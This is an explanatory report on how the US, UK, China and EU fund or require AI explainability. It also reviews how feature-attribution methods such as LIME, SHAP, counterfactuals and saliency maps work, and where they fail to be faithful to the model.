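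Meanwhile, the White House had published *America's AI Action Plan* in July 2025, with a section on interpretability, control and robustness. The plan noted that developers understand language models in general terms but often cannot explain a particular output. This makes the models' behaviour hard to predict, and so makes them hard to use in defence or other work where lives are at stake. The White House wanted to understand AI so that the government could predict what it would do, whereas the council in 2016 had wanted users to understand AI so that they could trust it. The plan recommended that DARPA lead a research programme and that the forthcoming national research plan, which had still not appeared a year later, make interpretability a priority.

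Each year the White House tells federal agencies which kinds of research to favour in their budget requests. In its memo for fiscal 2027, issued in September 2025, it put AI and other emerging technologies first. It named "the interpretability, controllability, and steerability of AI systems" as one of four areas of emphasis in fundamental AI research, along with new architectures, more efficient techniques, and security and resistance to attack.

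A year later, the president's science adviser and budget director, Kratsios and Vought (2026), dropped interpretability from the priorities. *Ushering in a New Golden Age of American Innovation*, issued on 21 July 2026, set out their priorities for fiscal 2028 without mentioning either interpretability or explainability of AI. Their priority for AI was the Genesis Mission, which aims to use the technology to double the productivity of American research within a decade. They wanted it to avoid crowding parts of AI research "where private capital is already abundant". Their list of foundational topics in mathematics and computer science ranged from cryptography to statistics but did not include the study of how AI models work.

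The omission may matter less than it seems, because Kratsios and Vought asked agencies to favour AI work that industry is unlikely to pursue on its own. An agency could argue that such work includes some interpretability research, as DARPA had argued seven weeks earlier.

### AI Forge

DARPA launched AI Forge on 1 June 2026, jointly with the National Science Foundation (NSF), the main federal funder of university computer science. The programme carries out the Action Plan's recommendation and has three research areas, one of which is interpretability. DARPA assumes that companies neglect some problems important for national security because solving them has no immediate commercial use. DARPA's guide to the programme lists five interpretability challenges for researchers. The guide draws on a January 2026 workshop with eight leading AI companies and the chief AI officers of more than 15 defence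 and intelligence agencies, and DARPA plans to update it every six months.

The first is to find what causes a model's decisions. Many current methods show only that a feature was associated with a decision. DARPA wants to know which internal mechanisms produced the decision, how they would behave under stress and how they change during use, so that operators can predict failures. It also hopes scientists could use the same tools to examine models trained on scientific data and extract ideas that no person has had.

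In the second challenge, investigators cannot see inside the AI system. It may fail only after a long series of interactions, because of a small event much earlier or a gradual drift in its behaviour. Researchers would have to find the cause and state it so that others can test it. DARPA wants tools that monitor systems continuously and keep reliable records, much like the recorders the council asked for in 2023, so that people can assign responsibility and prevent similar failures.

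The third challenge is scale. Experts cannot analyse every new model by hand, so DARPA wants software that produces explanations automatically and fits them to each user's job. It warns that such software could write "fluent but unfaithful narratives" and lead people to trust systems far too much, so it also wants the explanations to be continuously verified. This is probably the hardest part of the challenge, because users' ratings cannot be used to verify explanations, as Jacovi and Goldberg argued.

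The fourth deals with agents, AI systems that carry out a task over many steps, using tools and acting on what they find. An operator needs to know why an agent took a series of actions, and any fault might lie in its goals, its plan, its choice of tools or what it stored in memory. DARPA suggests researchers might identify common failures by their behavioural "fingerprints", or trace strange behaviour to a particular part of the agent's training. It also wants ways to reconstruct an agent's internal state and show how far ahead it was planning.

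The last challenge, on AI for scientific discovery, uses "interpretability" most loosely. DARPA asks how to evaluate a system's research once the system surpasses human experts. A computer can check a formal proof and a laboratory can repeat an experiment, but choosing a promising hypothesis takes judgement, and the hypothesis may not be confirmed until much later. DARPA wants evidence that other scientists can trace and reproduce, and tests of the AI judges that might help to assess it. Most of this concerns whether a result is correct, which scientists can sometimes establish without knowing how the system reached it.

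### How the reason affects the research

The three reasons for wanting explanations have mostly accumulated rather than replaced one another. XAI was also a military programme, and DARPA still worries about misplaced trust. But what researchers have to show depends on which reason matters most. If the aim is appropriate trust, they need to test explanations on users, as the XAI teams did. If the aim is ethical, an explanation has to reach the people a decision affects or help an auditor find bias. If the aim is to predict how a military system will fail, the explanation must above all be faithful, because a false one could give people confidence in the system under the conditions where it fails.

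DARPA expects some military systems to act too fast for traditional human oversight. Nobody could read a reason for each action in time to stop it, so explanations would have to help commanders decide beforehand whether and where to use a system, or help investigators reconstruct afterwards what happened.

AI Forge fits this change of emphasis. In the interpretability challenges, DARPA repeatedly asks for causal claims that researchers can test and for benchmarks that resemble real missions, which should produce better evidence on whether explanations are accurate. It does not ask researchers to compare people who receive explanations with people who do not, a comparison that was central to XAI, so they risk developing faithful methods that operators cannot use. DARPA does want explanations suited to different users' roles, so some projects may well test them on people anyway.

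### What the spending shows

Explainability's place in a national strategy is weak evidence of spending on it. The National Science and Technology Council coordinates agencies, but Congress sets their budgets and the agencies choose the projects. According to the council, the government invested about $1.1 billion in unclassified AI research and development in 2015. NSF's *Super Intelligence* puts the foundation's current investment at more than $700 million a year. Both figures cover AI in general and do not show how much goes to explainability.

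Explainability's share of research funding would be hard to calculate even with a full list of projects, because many have several aims. *AI assurance the aim of new DARPA program* (Daigle, 2026) describes CLARA, which combines machine learning with automated reasoning so that people can verify a system's results through logical proofs. DARPA wants "strong logical explainability" from it, but also speed and reliability. *UMD Researcher Helps Lay the Mathematical Foundation* (Ventsias, 2026) reports a similar defence project, worth $7.5 million over five years. One of its researchers hopes it will help AI to explain how it reaches conclusions, but the team is also pursuing efficiency and better decisions under uncertainty. An analyst could reasonably count all or none of this money as explainability research. Keyword searches have also become less dependable, because the NSF has begun replacing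 "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" under an executive order of September 2026.

AI Forge offers the clearest link between a recommendation and a budget. The Department of War, formerly the Department of Defense, gave a figure of $40 million for it in an October 2026 press release, carried by The St Kitts Nevis Observer as *Department of War Executes White House Strategy for a New Golden Age*. The department did not specify the period or how much would go to interpretability. The Genesis Mission, the administration's preferred AI programme, received $159 million, about four times as much, in a single set of awards that month, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOE Awards $159M to 12 Genesis Mission Phase II Projects*.

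According to GovSignals' *About AI Forge*, first-round projects last 12 months and can cost at most $1.5 million each, with computing costs listed separately. If all $40 million went to projects of that size, it would pay for about 26. Each university could submit only one proposal, on one challenge, so a university that chose interpretability could not also propose work on AI control or resistance to attack. At the end of August 2026, more than a year after the Action Plan recommended the programme, GovSignals listed 129 participating institutions and no active projects. DARPA does not appear to have announced any awards since, so the programme's interpretability research has apparently not begun.

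Spending can also start before a strategy is published or continue after priorities change. DARPA invited proposals for XAI two months before the council published the 2016 plan, and the Department of War was still promoting AI Forge three months after Kratsios and Vought left interpretability off their list. Fiscal 2028 begins in October 2027, so any effect of that omission should first appear in the agencies' budget requests.

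## What have other governments funded or required?

American agencies have mostly paid researchers to make AI explainable. Britain and China have done the same, for partly different reasons. The European Union has also passed legislation that will require some companies to explain their systems, whether or not researchers have found a good way to do it.

### The United Kingdom

UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the UK's largest public funder of research, published its first AI strategy in February 2026. It aims to make the UK a global leader by 2031 in "explainable, human-in-the-loop systems", as well as in AI agents, sustainable models and edge computing, which means running AI on or near local devices. When UKRI announced the strategy, it listed explainable AI and human-in-the-loop systems as separate areas and did not argue that one needs the other, although the quoted phrase seems to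 link explanation to human oversight. The strategy also includes explainability under responsible and trustworthy AI, as a topic for technical research alongside safety and the reduction of bias.

Six months later the agency invited proposals on explainable AI alone. UKRI's *Next generation artificial intelligence (AI)* asks for "speculative and high-risk fundamental research" that could bring a step change in the explainability of future systems. UKRI's reasons are partly economic. It thinks concerns about transparency, safety, bias and accountability have begun to hold back the use of AI in high-stakes work such as health care and finance. It hopes explainable systems will win public confidence and open new markets for British companies.

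Under the call, a team might explain a single output after the fact, for instance by showing what change in the input would have altered it. It might study a network's internal mechanisms, or the steps a system takes to reach an answer, including its written reasoning and tool use. It could also build a system that is easier to understand from the start because it has to obey known laws of physics. UKRI also counts research on measuring and communicating the uncertainty of an output as explainability research. That seems sensible, since information about uncertainty helped people reject wrong advice in Mercado and colleagues' experiment.

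UKRI also lists how different audiences understand explanations as one of the questions the field tries to answer, but it will not fund projects that are mostly non-technical, such as purely social science, legal or ethical studies. A team that invents a new kind of explanation could presumably test it on nurses as part of the project, but a team that mainly wanted to watch nurses use an existing system would probably need other funding. DARPA's XAI programme, by contrast, required its teams to test their systems on people.

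The UK Energy Research Centre (UKERC) listing *Next generation artificial intelligence (AI)* (2026) gives the fund's total as £12.05 million, with a maximum of £602,500 for each project, while UKRI's own figure is "up to £10 million over two years". The listed total is exactly 20 times the maximum, and UKRI expects to award about 20 grants, according to its *Equality Impact Assessment* (2026). But £602,500 is the full cost of a project, and UKRI pays only 80% of it, or £482,000. Twenty grants of that size would cost UKRI £9.64 million, which is consistent with its own figure.

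UKRI has committed £1.6 billion directly to AI over the four years to 2030, its biggest single area of investment. The call would use about 0.6% of that money. Its annual rate would be £5 million, compared with an average of £400 million a year for AI as a whole. The agency is spending more than three times as much as the call's total, £36 million, to upgrade one supercomputer in Cambridge, and up to £250 million on cloud computing for AI researchers. Computers are more expensive than small theoretical projects, so these sums are a poor guide to how much UKRI values each kind of work. Researchers can also get money for explainability through UKRI's ordinary grants, but the call is the only funding it has set aside for explainability by name. The summary of the year's AI investments in its delivery plan for 2026 to 2027 does not mention the subject.

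UKRI describes the call as a pilot and hopes to follow it with others on emerging priorities in AI if budgets allow. It chose to award many small grants so that it can take more risks. Applicants do not have to promise a working product within two years, or even success. They review one another's proposals, and UKRI ranks the proposals by those reviews without convening a panel of experts. Applications closed on 20 October 2026 and projects start on 1 February 2027, so the last projects should finish in early 2029. That leaves about two years to turn any successes into the leadership UKRI wants by 2031.

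### China

China's State Council, the country's cabinet, issued a national AI plan in July 2017 to make China the world's primary centre of AI innovation by 2030. In DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017), the aim relevant to explainability is "AI with high interpretative and strong generalization capabilities". The phrase ends a sentence on advanced machine learning, which the plan groups with other long-term topics, including brain-inspired and quantum computing. The council put research on systems where "the human is in the loop" under a separate heading, hybrid intelligence. It expected people and machines working together to become the main way of producing goods and services, but it did not list explanation among the things such work would need.

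The National Natural Science Foundation of China (NSFC), which funds basic research, has since set up a programme with the same two aims, making AI methods explainable and generalisable. NSFC's *Guide to the 2025 Annual Projects for the Major Research Program* (2025) lists poor explainability among the basic scientific problems of deep learning, along with unreliability under changed conditions and heavy dependence on data. The foundation wants a theory of why deep learning works, and new methods that combine learning with explicit rules and are accurate as well as explainable. It also wants researchers to apply these methods to problems in science. The guide's translator notes that the Chinese term can mean either "explainable" or "interpretable". NYU Shanghai's *2026 NSFC Major Research Plan* (2026), a notice to the university's researchers, uses "interpretable", so an English-language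 search for only one of these words could miss the programme.

Most of the explanations the foundation asks for would go to scientists. In 2025 NSFC wanted explainable models that would reveal the microscopic mechanisms of chemical reactions. It also wanted an explainable model for diagnosing rare diseases, which doctors would presumably use. NSFC came closest to the subject of teamwork in its *Notice on the Release of the "Guide to the 2023 Annual Projects"* (2023). In a list of 18 research directions, it gave half a sentence, under human-computer interaction, to a request for explainable methods for decisions that take several rounds of interaction.

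By 2026 the programme rarely mentioned explainability outside its title and general aims. NSFC's *可解释、可通用的下一代人工智能方法重大研究计划 2026 年度项目指南* (2026), the guide to that year's projects, sets out 11 research directions, and only the one on scientific imaging uses the word. Another direction is about understanding AI in a broader sense, including why large models improve as they grow and why their training sometimes becomes unstable. This research could help engineers train better models but would not explain a model's answer to a user. A third direction is to build a model that reads pathology slides, using the records of at least 500,000 patients, and test it in at least 100 medical institutions. The foundation sets targets for the model's size and data but does not ask that it explain its findings to pathologists.

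The programme's total budget is therefore a high estimate of what China spends on explainability through it. Multiplying the planned number of grants by their size gives 38 to 48 million yuan for 2023, 48 to 60 million for 2025 and 22 to 30 million for 2026. At 7.2 yuan to the dollar, the 2026 figure is about $3 million to $4 million, which would also cover projects on fusion reactors and aircraft engines. UKRI's single call is larger than any of these rounds. However, the British grants include buildings and other indirect costs, which the Chinese figures leave out. The Chinese foundation has also invited proposals repeatedly since at least 2023.

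### European law and the people who use AI at work

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets some of its heaviest requirements for "high-risk" systems, including many used in hiring, lending, education and policing. Article 13 requires the company that makes such a system to design it so that the organisation using it (the "deployer") can interpret its output and use it appropriately. The company must also supply instructions that cover the system's purpose, its accuracy, the known circumstances in which it could cause harm and, when appropriate, how well it works for particular groups of people. Where applicable, the instructions must describe any features that help to explain an output.

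That last requirement does not clearly oblige the maker to give a reason for each output, and a good manual could supply most of what Article 13 lists. This isn't necessarily a fault, because much of the information concerns when a system is likely to be wrong, and the workers in the Marvin game managed with that knowledge alone.

Article 14 concerns the people who oversee the system while it is running. The maker must enable them to understand what the system can and cannot do, notice when it malfunctions, interpret its output correctly, override or stop it, and stay aware of "automation bias", the tendency to rely too much on a machine. These people therefore have the power to reject wrong advice, and Article 13 gives them some of the knowledge they need to do it well. Neither article expressly requires the maker to show by experiment that people with this power and knowledge catch the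 system's errors, although the US National Science and Technology Council had warned in 2023 that they do not always do so.

Nobody has to comply with these two articles yet. The rules for systems that the Act lists by their use, such as software that screens job applicants, were due to apply from August 2026. An amendment called the Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, moved that date to 2 December 2027, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The date for AI in products already covered by EU safety laws is now 2 August 2028. A sepsis alert sold as a medical device would probably fall into this group.

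### European law and the people affected

Article 86 of the Act gives people a right to an explanation when an organisation bases a decision about them on the output of a high-risk system, even if they have never seen the system. The decision must have legal or similarly serious effects, and the person must think it has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. They can then ask the organisation to explain the part the AI played and the main elements of the decision. A bank might answer that a loan officer relied mainly on a credit score and refused the loan because the applicant already had large debts. It would probably not have to say how the software calculated the score.

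The right to an explanation under Article 86 covers most of the uses on the Act's list, but not AI that is high-risk only because it is part of a regulated product. The maker of a sepsis alert might therefore have to give the hospital information under Article 13, while a patient treated because of the alert might have no right to an explanation. The patient might have that right if the alert counted as emergency triage, which is on the list.

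An older law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), already gives people a right to information about automated decisions. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) interpreted the law in February 2025 in case C-203/22. According to the court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (CJEU, 2025), an Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month on the basis of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The customer wanted to know how the assessment worked, and an Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet had broken the law by not providing "meaningful information about the logic involved". Another Austrian court, which had to enforce that decision, then asked the CJEU what the company had to disclose.

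The CJEU ruled that the company must describe the procedure and principles "actually applied", so that the customer can understand which personal data it used and how. datenschutz notizen's *ECJ judgement on credit scoring* quotes the judgment as requiring an explanation in a "concise, transparent, intelligible and easily accessible form". Handing over the algorithm is not enough, because it is neither concise nor intelligible. One suitable way might be to tell the customer how far different personal data would have changed the result.

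The ruling covers both standards an explanation can meet. The words "actually applied" require a faithful explanation, so a company could not satisfy the court with a plausible story about how credit scores usually work. The ban on merely handing over the algorithm means the explanation must also be useful to an ordinary customer. The suggestion about different data would also supply the kind of contrast Miller describes. A refused customer who is told "You would have passed with one fewer unpaid bill" learns why the answer was no rather than yes. The court did not have to settle whether existing methods can reliably produce such replies for a complex model.

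Companies often object that an explanation would give away trade secrets. The CJEU ruled that a company making this objection must show the information to a regulator or a court, which then weighs the company's interests against the customer's and decides how much the customer may see. A national law may not automatically rule out access whenever a trade secret is at stake.

The GDPR right applies to decisions that a machine makes without meaningful human involvement. If this were the only right, an organisation could avoid explaining its decisions by having an employee make them with the software's help. Article 86 makes this harder by covering decisions that people make on the basis of an AI's output, though it applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right. The duty to explain may also fall on a different company. In Austria the customer was entitled to an explanation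 from the firm that produced the score, whereas under Article 86 a person would ask the organisation that used it.

### Who is meant to receive the explanation

European law is the most specific about who should receive an explanation, because a legal duty has to be owed to somebody. The United States first sought explanations for analysts and operators who use AI in their work, and later added people affected by decisions and people who investigate failures. UKRI mentions different audiences and levels of expertise but lets applicants choose among them. In China the main recipients are researchers, who might learn chemistry from an explainable model or use a theory of deep learning to build a better model.

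The choice of audience affects what counts as a good explanation. A loan officer deciding whether to trust a score needs to know when such scores tend to be wrong. The applicant usually hears about the score after the decision, and needs to know whether it used false information and what would have changed the result. Telling the applicant that a smaller debt would have led to approval answers part of this. It would not help the officer much, because it is just as true of a badly designed score as of a good one. A single explanation screen built for both people may not give either of them what they need.

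Neither UKRI nor the NSFC requires the teams it funds to test their explanations on the professionals or members of the public who would receive them. UKRI's projects could run until early 2029, after both dates on which the EU's postponed duties take effect, so companies will have to choose their methods before most of that research is finished.

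## How are explanations of a single prediction computed, and are they true of the model?

A European company that has to explain a credit score or a hiring decision will probably use existing software. The two best-known tools, LIME and SHAP, date from 2016 and 2017. Both produce a feature attribution, which gives each input (or "feature") a score for how much it contributed to one prediction. The "top reasons" on a sepsis alert could be the inputs with the highest scores. In their general forms, both tools feed the model altered inputs and record the outputs without examining its internals, so they work on a neural network as well as on a decision tree. However, the explanation then depends on which altered inputs the tool tries.

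### LIME

In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced LIME, short for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations". They reasoned that a model too complicated to describe as a whole may still behave simply near one case, much as a winding road looks straight over a few metres. To explain why a program has classified a message as being about atheism, LIME goes through five steps:

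1. Split the message into parts that a person would recognise, in this case words. For a photograph, the parts would be patches of similar pixels.
2. Make several thousand copies of the message, each with some words removed at random.
3. Run the program on every copy and record its output.
4. Weight the copies so that those most like the original count most.
5. Find a short formula, using perhaps ten words, that comes close to the program's outputs on the weighted copies. The number it attaches to each word is that word's attribution.

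In mathematical terms, LIME looks for the simple model *g* that minimises

L(f, g, π) + Ω(g)

where *f* is the original model, L is the squared difference between the two models' outputs on the altered copies, π is the weight for closeness and Ω is a penalty for complexity.

Ribeiro and colleagues tried LIME on a program that separated messages about Christianity from messages about atheism with 94% accuracy. LIME showed that the program relied on words such as "Posting", which came from the message headers. That word appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were about atheism. The program had learned a quirk of its data and would probably have failed on messages from other sources, which the accuracy figure did not reveal.

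LIME cannot explain every prediction. If a model labels photographs "retro" because they are sepia-toned, removing patches will not reveal the reason. If the model's behaviour changes sharply even among inputs close to the one being explained, no short formula will fit it well. Ribeiro and colleagues suggested measuring how well the formula fits and showing users the result.

### Shapley values

SHAP takes its method from game theory. In 1953 Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide a joint gain among the players who produced it. The players join one at a time, and each gets credit for the amount they add to the total. Each player's share is the average of that credit over every possible joining order. In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) treated a model's inputs as the players and its prediction as the gain.

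Suppose a risk score is 10 with neither of two inputs known, 30 with only A, 20 with only B and 60 with both. If A comes first, it adds 20 and B then adds 30. If B comes first, it adds 10 and A then adds 40. The method averages over both orders, giving A 30 points and B 20, which add up to the total rise of 50. Alone, A would add 20 and B would add 10. The other 20 points come from the combination, and the method splits them equally. Someone who sees only the averages of 30 and 20 cannot tell that the two inputs interact.

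For any number of inputs, the Shapley value of input *i* is

φ<sub>i</sub> = Σ<sub>S ⊆ N∖{i}</sub> [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

N is the set of all *n* inputs, S is any group of them that leaves out *i*, and v(S) is the score with only the inputs in S known. The fraction is the share of all possible orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before *i*. A model with 20 inputs has more than 500,000 such groups for each input, so software usually estimates the result from a sample.

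Lundberg and Lee proved that only this division has all three of these attractive properties: the attributions add up to the prediction, an absent input gets no credit, and an input's credit never falls when the model changes to give it a larger effect. The proof helped make SHAP popular, but it assumes v(S) has already been defined.

### What "not known" means

Most models cannot produce a score with an input missing, so somebody has to choose what to put in its place. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, compared several choices and found that they gave very different results. An invented sepsis model that gives a score of 80 to anyone with high lactate and 0 to everyone else shows why. Blood pressure is one of the model's inputs but has no effect on the score. Half of the hospital's patients have both high lactate and low blood pressure, and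 the other half have neither. The table divides the score of a patient who has both.

| What replaces an unknown input | Neither known | Lactate only | Blood pressure only | Both | Credit to lactate | Credit to blood pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average over patients who match on the known inputs | 40 | 80 | 80 | 80 | 20 | 20 |
| Average over all patients' values | 40 | 80 | 40 | 80 | 40 | 0 |
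| Value from one healthy patient | 0 | 80 | 0 | 80 | 80 | 0 |

Low blood pressure is a sign that lactate is high, so averaging over matching patients gives blood pressure half the credit even though the model never uses it. Sundararajan and Najmi saw the same effect in a diabetes model that used only three of its ten inputs. The other seven still received credit. An auditor who relied on such scores could wrongly conclude that a lender's model uses an applicant's sex.

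Averaging over all patients avoids this mistake, but it tests the model on combinations that may never occur in this hospital, such as high lactate with normal blood pressure. The two averages are guaranteed to agree only when the inputs are statistically independent, as Sarpong and Commey (2026) note in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of these methods. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP using matching cases but then assumed independence to make the calculation easier, so "SHAP" can refer to either average.

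Comparing the patient with one healthy patient makes the contrast explicit, and the healthy patient is Miller's foil. *The Explanation Game* (2019) shows that the averages can also be broken down into comparisons with single reference cases. All three rows of the table are correct answers to different questions, but readers can rarely tell which question a list of "top reasons" answers.

### Counterfactual explanations

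"Had your income been €5,000 higher, the bank would have granted the loan" is a counterfactual explanation. Software produces one by searching for a small change to the inputs that would alter the decision. People usually want this kind of contrast, and the Court of Justice suggested something similar for credit scores. The explanation is also easy to check, because anyone with access to the model can enter the higher income and see whether the decision changes.

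Many such statements may be true at once. Paying off a debt or waiting a year might also have secured the loan, and the software has to select which to mention. *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) proves that no method can have all the properties people might reasonably want, and that different compatible sets of properties lead to different kinds of counterfactual. According to *A Geometric View of Counterfactual Behavior* (2026), models with similar accuracy can also differ a good deal in how much a case has to change before the prediction does. Two banks with equally accurate models could therefore give the same applicant quite different advice, each correctly describing its own model.

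### Heat maps

For images, software can give every pixel a score and display the scores as a heat map. The simplest map shows the gradient, which is how much the model's output would change if a pixel changed slightly. Gradient maps tend to be noisy, so researchers developed alternatives. SmoothGrad averages the maps of several copies of the image with random noise added. Integrated Gradients adds up the gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one, and is closely related to the Shapley value. GradCAM uses a late layer of the network and highlights broad regions. Guided backpropagation traces the output back through the network while discarding negative signals, and its maps often look like neat outlines of objects.

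*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) showed that a map's neat outline is a poor guide to whether it reflects what a network has learned. If it does, the map should change when researchers destroy that learning. In one test, the researchers replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, one layer after another. In another, they trained a network on images with shuffled labels, so that it could only memorise the labels and had to guess on new images.

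Gradient and GradCAM maps changed substantially in these tests. Guided backpropagation's maps hardly changed even when all the weights were random, so they could not have been showing what the network had learned. They looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that outlines shapes without any training. Integrated Gradients' scores soon stopped matching the originals on which pixels counted for or against the prediction, but a viewer could still make out the bird in its maps after the researchers had randomised several layers.

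*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) qualified this result by finding that the outcome depends on the task. When each image contained several objects and only one determined the label, guided backpropagation highlighted the right object and passed. The original failures may therefore have been due to the images as well as the method. Passing is also only a minimum requirement, since a map can respond to a network's weights and still misrepresent what they do. More recently, *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) described an image classifier designed so that people can interpret it patch by patch. Its maps changed when the researchers randomised its weights.

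### When methods disagree

Data scientists often apply several methods to the same prediction. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 who used such tools at work, and 21 had seen the methods disagree. They also compared LIME, a version of SHAP and four gradient methods. One test used a neural network trained on COMPAS, a set of records about criminal defendants with seven inputs per person. For 10 of the 15 possible pairs of methods, the two methods' rankings of the inputs were negatively correlated in several cases, so inputs near the top of one ranking tended to be near the bottom of the other. The methods disagreed more on news articles, which had more inputs to rank. But LIME and SHAP agreed closely about which regions of a photograph mattered, with a rank correlation of 0.90.

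The group also showed conflicting explanations to people who work with these tools and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of the responses, people either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know how to choose.

Explanations can disagree without any of them being false. LIME estimates how the model responds near one case, while SHAP divides up the difference between the prediction for that case and an average prediction. *GRANITE* (2026) traces disagreements to how methods fill in missing inputs and how they handle the combined effects of inputs. It then looks for groups of cases in which the explanations agree, so a developer can see where the choice of method matters.

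Developers could also try to measure which explanation is more faithful, but *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) shows that existing measures can rank the same two explanations in different orders. For now, anyone who calls an explanation "faithful" needs to say by which measure.

### What an attribution cannot reveal

Income can get a positive attribution even when earning more would lower an applicant's score, although people often read a positive attribution as a sign that earning more would help. This can happen even with a very simple model. Suppose a loan model has only one input, income, and its score rises until €50,000 and then falls. An applicant who earns €55,000 may still score well above average. SHAP's attributions have to add up to the difference between the applicant's score and the average score, so income gets a large positive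 attribution, even though a higher income would lower the score.

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved a much more general result that covers every "complete" and "linear" method. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the model's prediction and a baseline, such as the average prediction. It is linear if, whenever a model adds together a separate effect for each input, each input's attribution depends only on that input's own effect. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties.

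Suppose an analyst uses such an attribution to test whether a model's score falls, rather than rises, as income increases near one applicant. The test's sensitivity is its chance of detecting a fall when there is one, and its specificity is its chance of correctly finding none. Both figures are for the model on which the test does worst. The theorem is

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Tossing a coin already reaches this limit, with one half for each. The proof keeps the model's behaviour near the applicant fixed and changes it further away to give the attribution any desired value. This works for families of models as flexible as neural networks, but not for linear models. The theorem also does not cover plain gradients, which correctly show the effect of a small enough change.

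A worst-case result does not show how real models behave, so the group trained ten networks on each of eight datasets and compared the attributions with what happened when they changed the inputs. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but no method clearly beat guessing on images. The image tests may matter less because they concerned single pixels, which few users ask about.

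Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding what one wants to know and then testing the model directly. For example, an engineer can test whether a hospital's watermark affects an X-ray model's output by altering the watermark many times and watching the output. In their example with ten pixels and a model whose output cannot change too abruptly, about 20,000 runs would be enough to detect an effect more than 90% of the time without false alarms. The required number of runs grows exponentially with the number of inputs, so the method suits narrow questions.

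### Confirmation and repairs since 2025

*Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) extends the negative results beyond SHAP. It defines an explanation as informative if it leaves someone who already knows the prediction with a less complex set of possible models. By this standard, gradients and counterfactuals are uninformative about smooth functions in general, and SHAP is uninformative about decision trees of unlimited depth. For example, if a model's output can change arbitrarily from one input to the next, an applicant who learns that €5,000 more would have secured the loan still can't tell whether €6,000 more would have.

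They also proved that these explanations become informative if the developer guarantees that the model is simple or that its output changes only gradually, or supplies an explanation that holds for a whole region around the case. Günther and colleagues doubt that these methods could satisfy Article 86 of the EU's AI Act without such additions. That seems too strong as a legal prediction, since an organisation might meet much of Article 86 by describing the part the AI played in its decision. But it is a good reason not to present a SHAP chart as proof of how a complex model works.

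Others have tried to repair SHAP by changing v(S). *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) starts from a tiny model with two inputs, each 0 or 1. When the first input is 1, the output is always 1. When it is 0, the output is 1.5 or −0.5, depending on the second input. If both inputs are 1, the first alone guarantees the output, yet SHAP gives it 0 and gives the second 0.25. The first input gets 0 because fixing it before the second raises the expected output by 0.25, fixing it after the second lowers it by 0.25, and SHAP averages the two.

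*The Explanation Game -- Rekindled* (2025) first set out their remedy, which makes v(S) equal to 1 if fixing the inputs in S guarantees the prediction and 0 otherwise. The first input then gets all the credit. For complex models, checking every possible case takes too long, so their software checks the guarantee only against a sample. They report essentially no correlation between the old and new rankings, but average overlap, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match, ranged from 0 for images of handwritten digits to 0.84 for one small dataset. The new scores show what was sufficient for a prediction, and someone who wants to know why a model's score was above average would still need the old ones.

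Attributions can also be unstable when inputs carry much the same information, as income and the ratio of debt to income often do. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) examined rankings of which inputs matter most to a model overall. In 68% of 77 public datasets, retraining the model with different random numbers could reverse the order of some inputs. Averaging over at least 25 models made reversals rare, but the average doesn't necessarily describe the one model a bank used to refuse an applicant.

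SHAP can also be unreliable when researchers apply it to a network's internals. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) finds that SHAP's rankings of signals inside a network disagree with the measured effects of those signals. Sarpong and Commey conclude that every attribution rests on assumptions, and propose a ten-item checklist for reporting them. The checklist would not make an explanation more accurate, but it would let readers see which assumptions the explanation depends on.

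### Models simple enough to read

*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) argues that models for medicine, criminal justice and other high-stakes work should be understandable from the start, instead of being explained afterwards. LIME and SHAP explain a complex model with a simpler one, which must differ from the original somewhere, or people could use it instead. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019), which Rudin co-wrote, expresses doubt that high-stakes work ever needs a black box and criticizes most developers for never trying to do without one.

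A generalised additive model is a good example of the alternative. It computes

score = b + f<sub>1</sub>(x<sub>1</sub>) + f<sub>2</sub>(x<sub>2</sub>) + …

where *b* is a constant and each *f* is a curve for one input. A doctor could find a patient's lactate on its curve, read off the points it adds and do the same for the other inputs. The explanation is faithful because it is the calculation itself. The doctor might also notice a curve that makes no medical sense, and an engineer could correct it.

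The evidence is now mixed on whether interpretability reduces accuracy for tabular data, which fits in a spreadsheet with a meaningful label on each column. Lundberg and Lee expressed the common view in 2017 that accuracy and interpretability were in tension, because complex models often did best on large datasets. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) reports that additive models remain competitive with neural networks on tabular data, particularly when there is little of it. *XNNTab* (2025) presents an interpretable neural network that matched XGBoost, a widely used method that combines many decision trees, on some datasets and did slightly worse on others. The network also beat older interpretable models on nearly all the datasets, so some of those models had been less accurate than an interpretable model could be.

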